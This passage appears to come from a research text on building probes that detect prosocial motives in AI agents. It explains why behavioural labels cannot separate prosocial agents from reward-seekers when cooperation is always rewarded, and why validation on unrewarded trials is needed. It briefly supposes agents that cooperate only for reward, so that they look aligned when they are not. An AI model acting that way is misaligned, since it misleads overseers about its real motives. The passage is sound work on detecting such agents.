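A probe for prosocial motives would also need labelled training examples, and the labels have to come from behaviour, as they did for the agents that chose freely. If cooperation is always rewarded in those examples, prosocial agents and reward-seekers get the same label, which gives the probe no basis for telling them apart. Researchers would first need unrewarded trials that the agents recognise as unrewarded. They could then use the probe where such trials are impractical, if they had checked it on agents whose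 behaviour in both rewarded and unrewarded trials they already knew.
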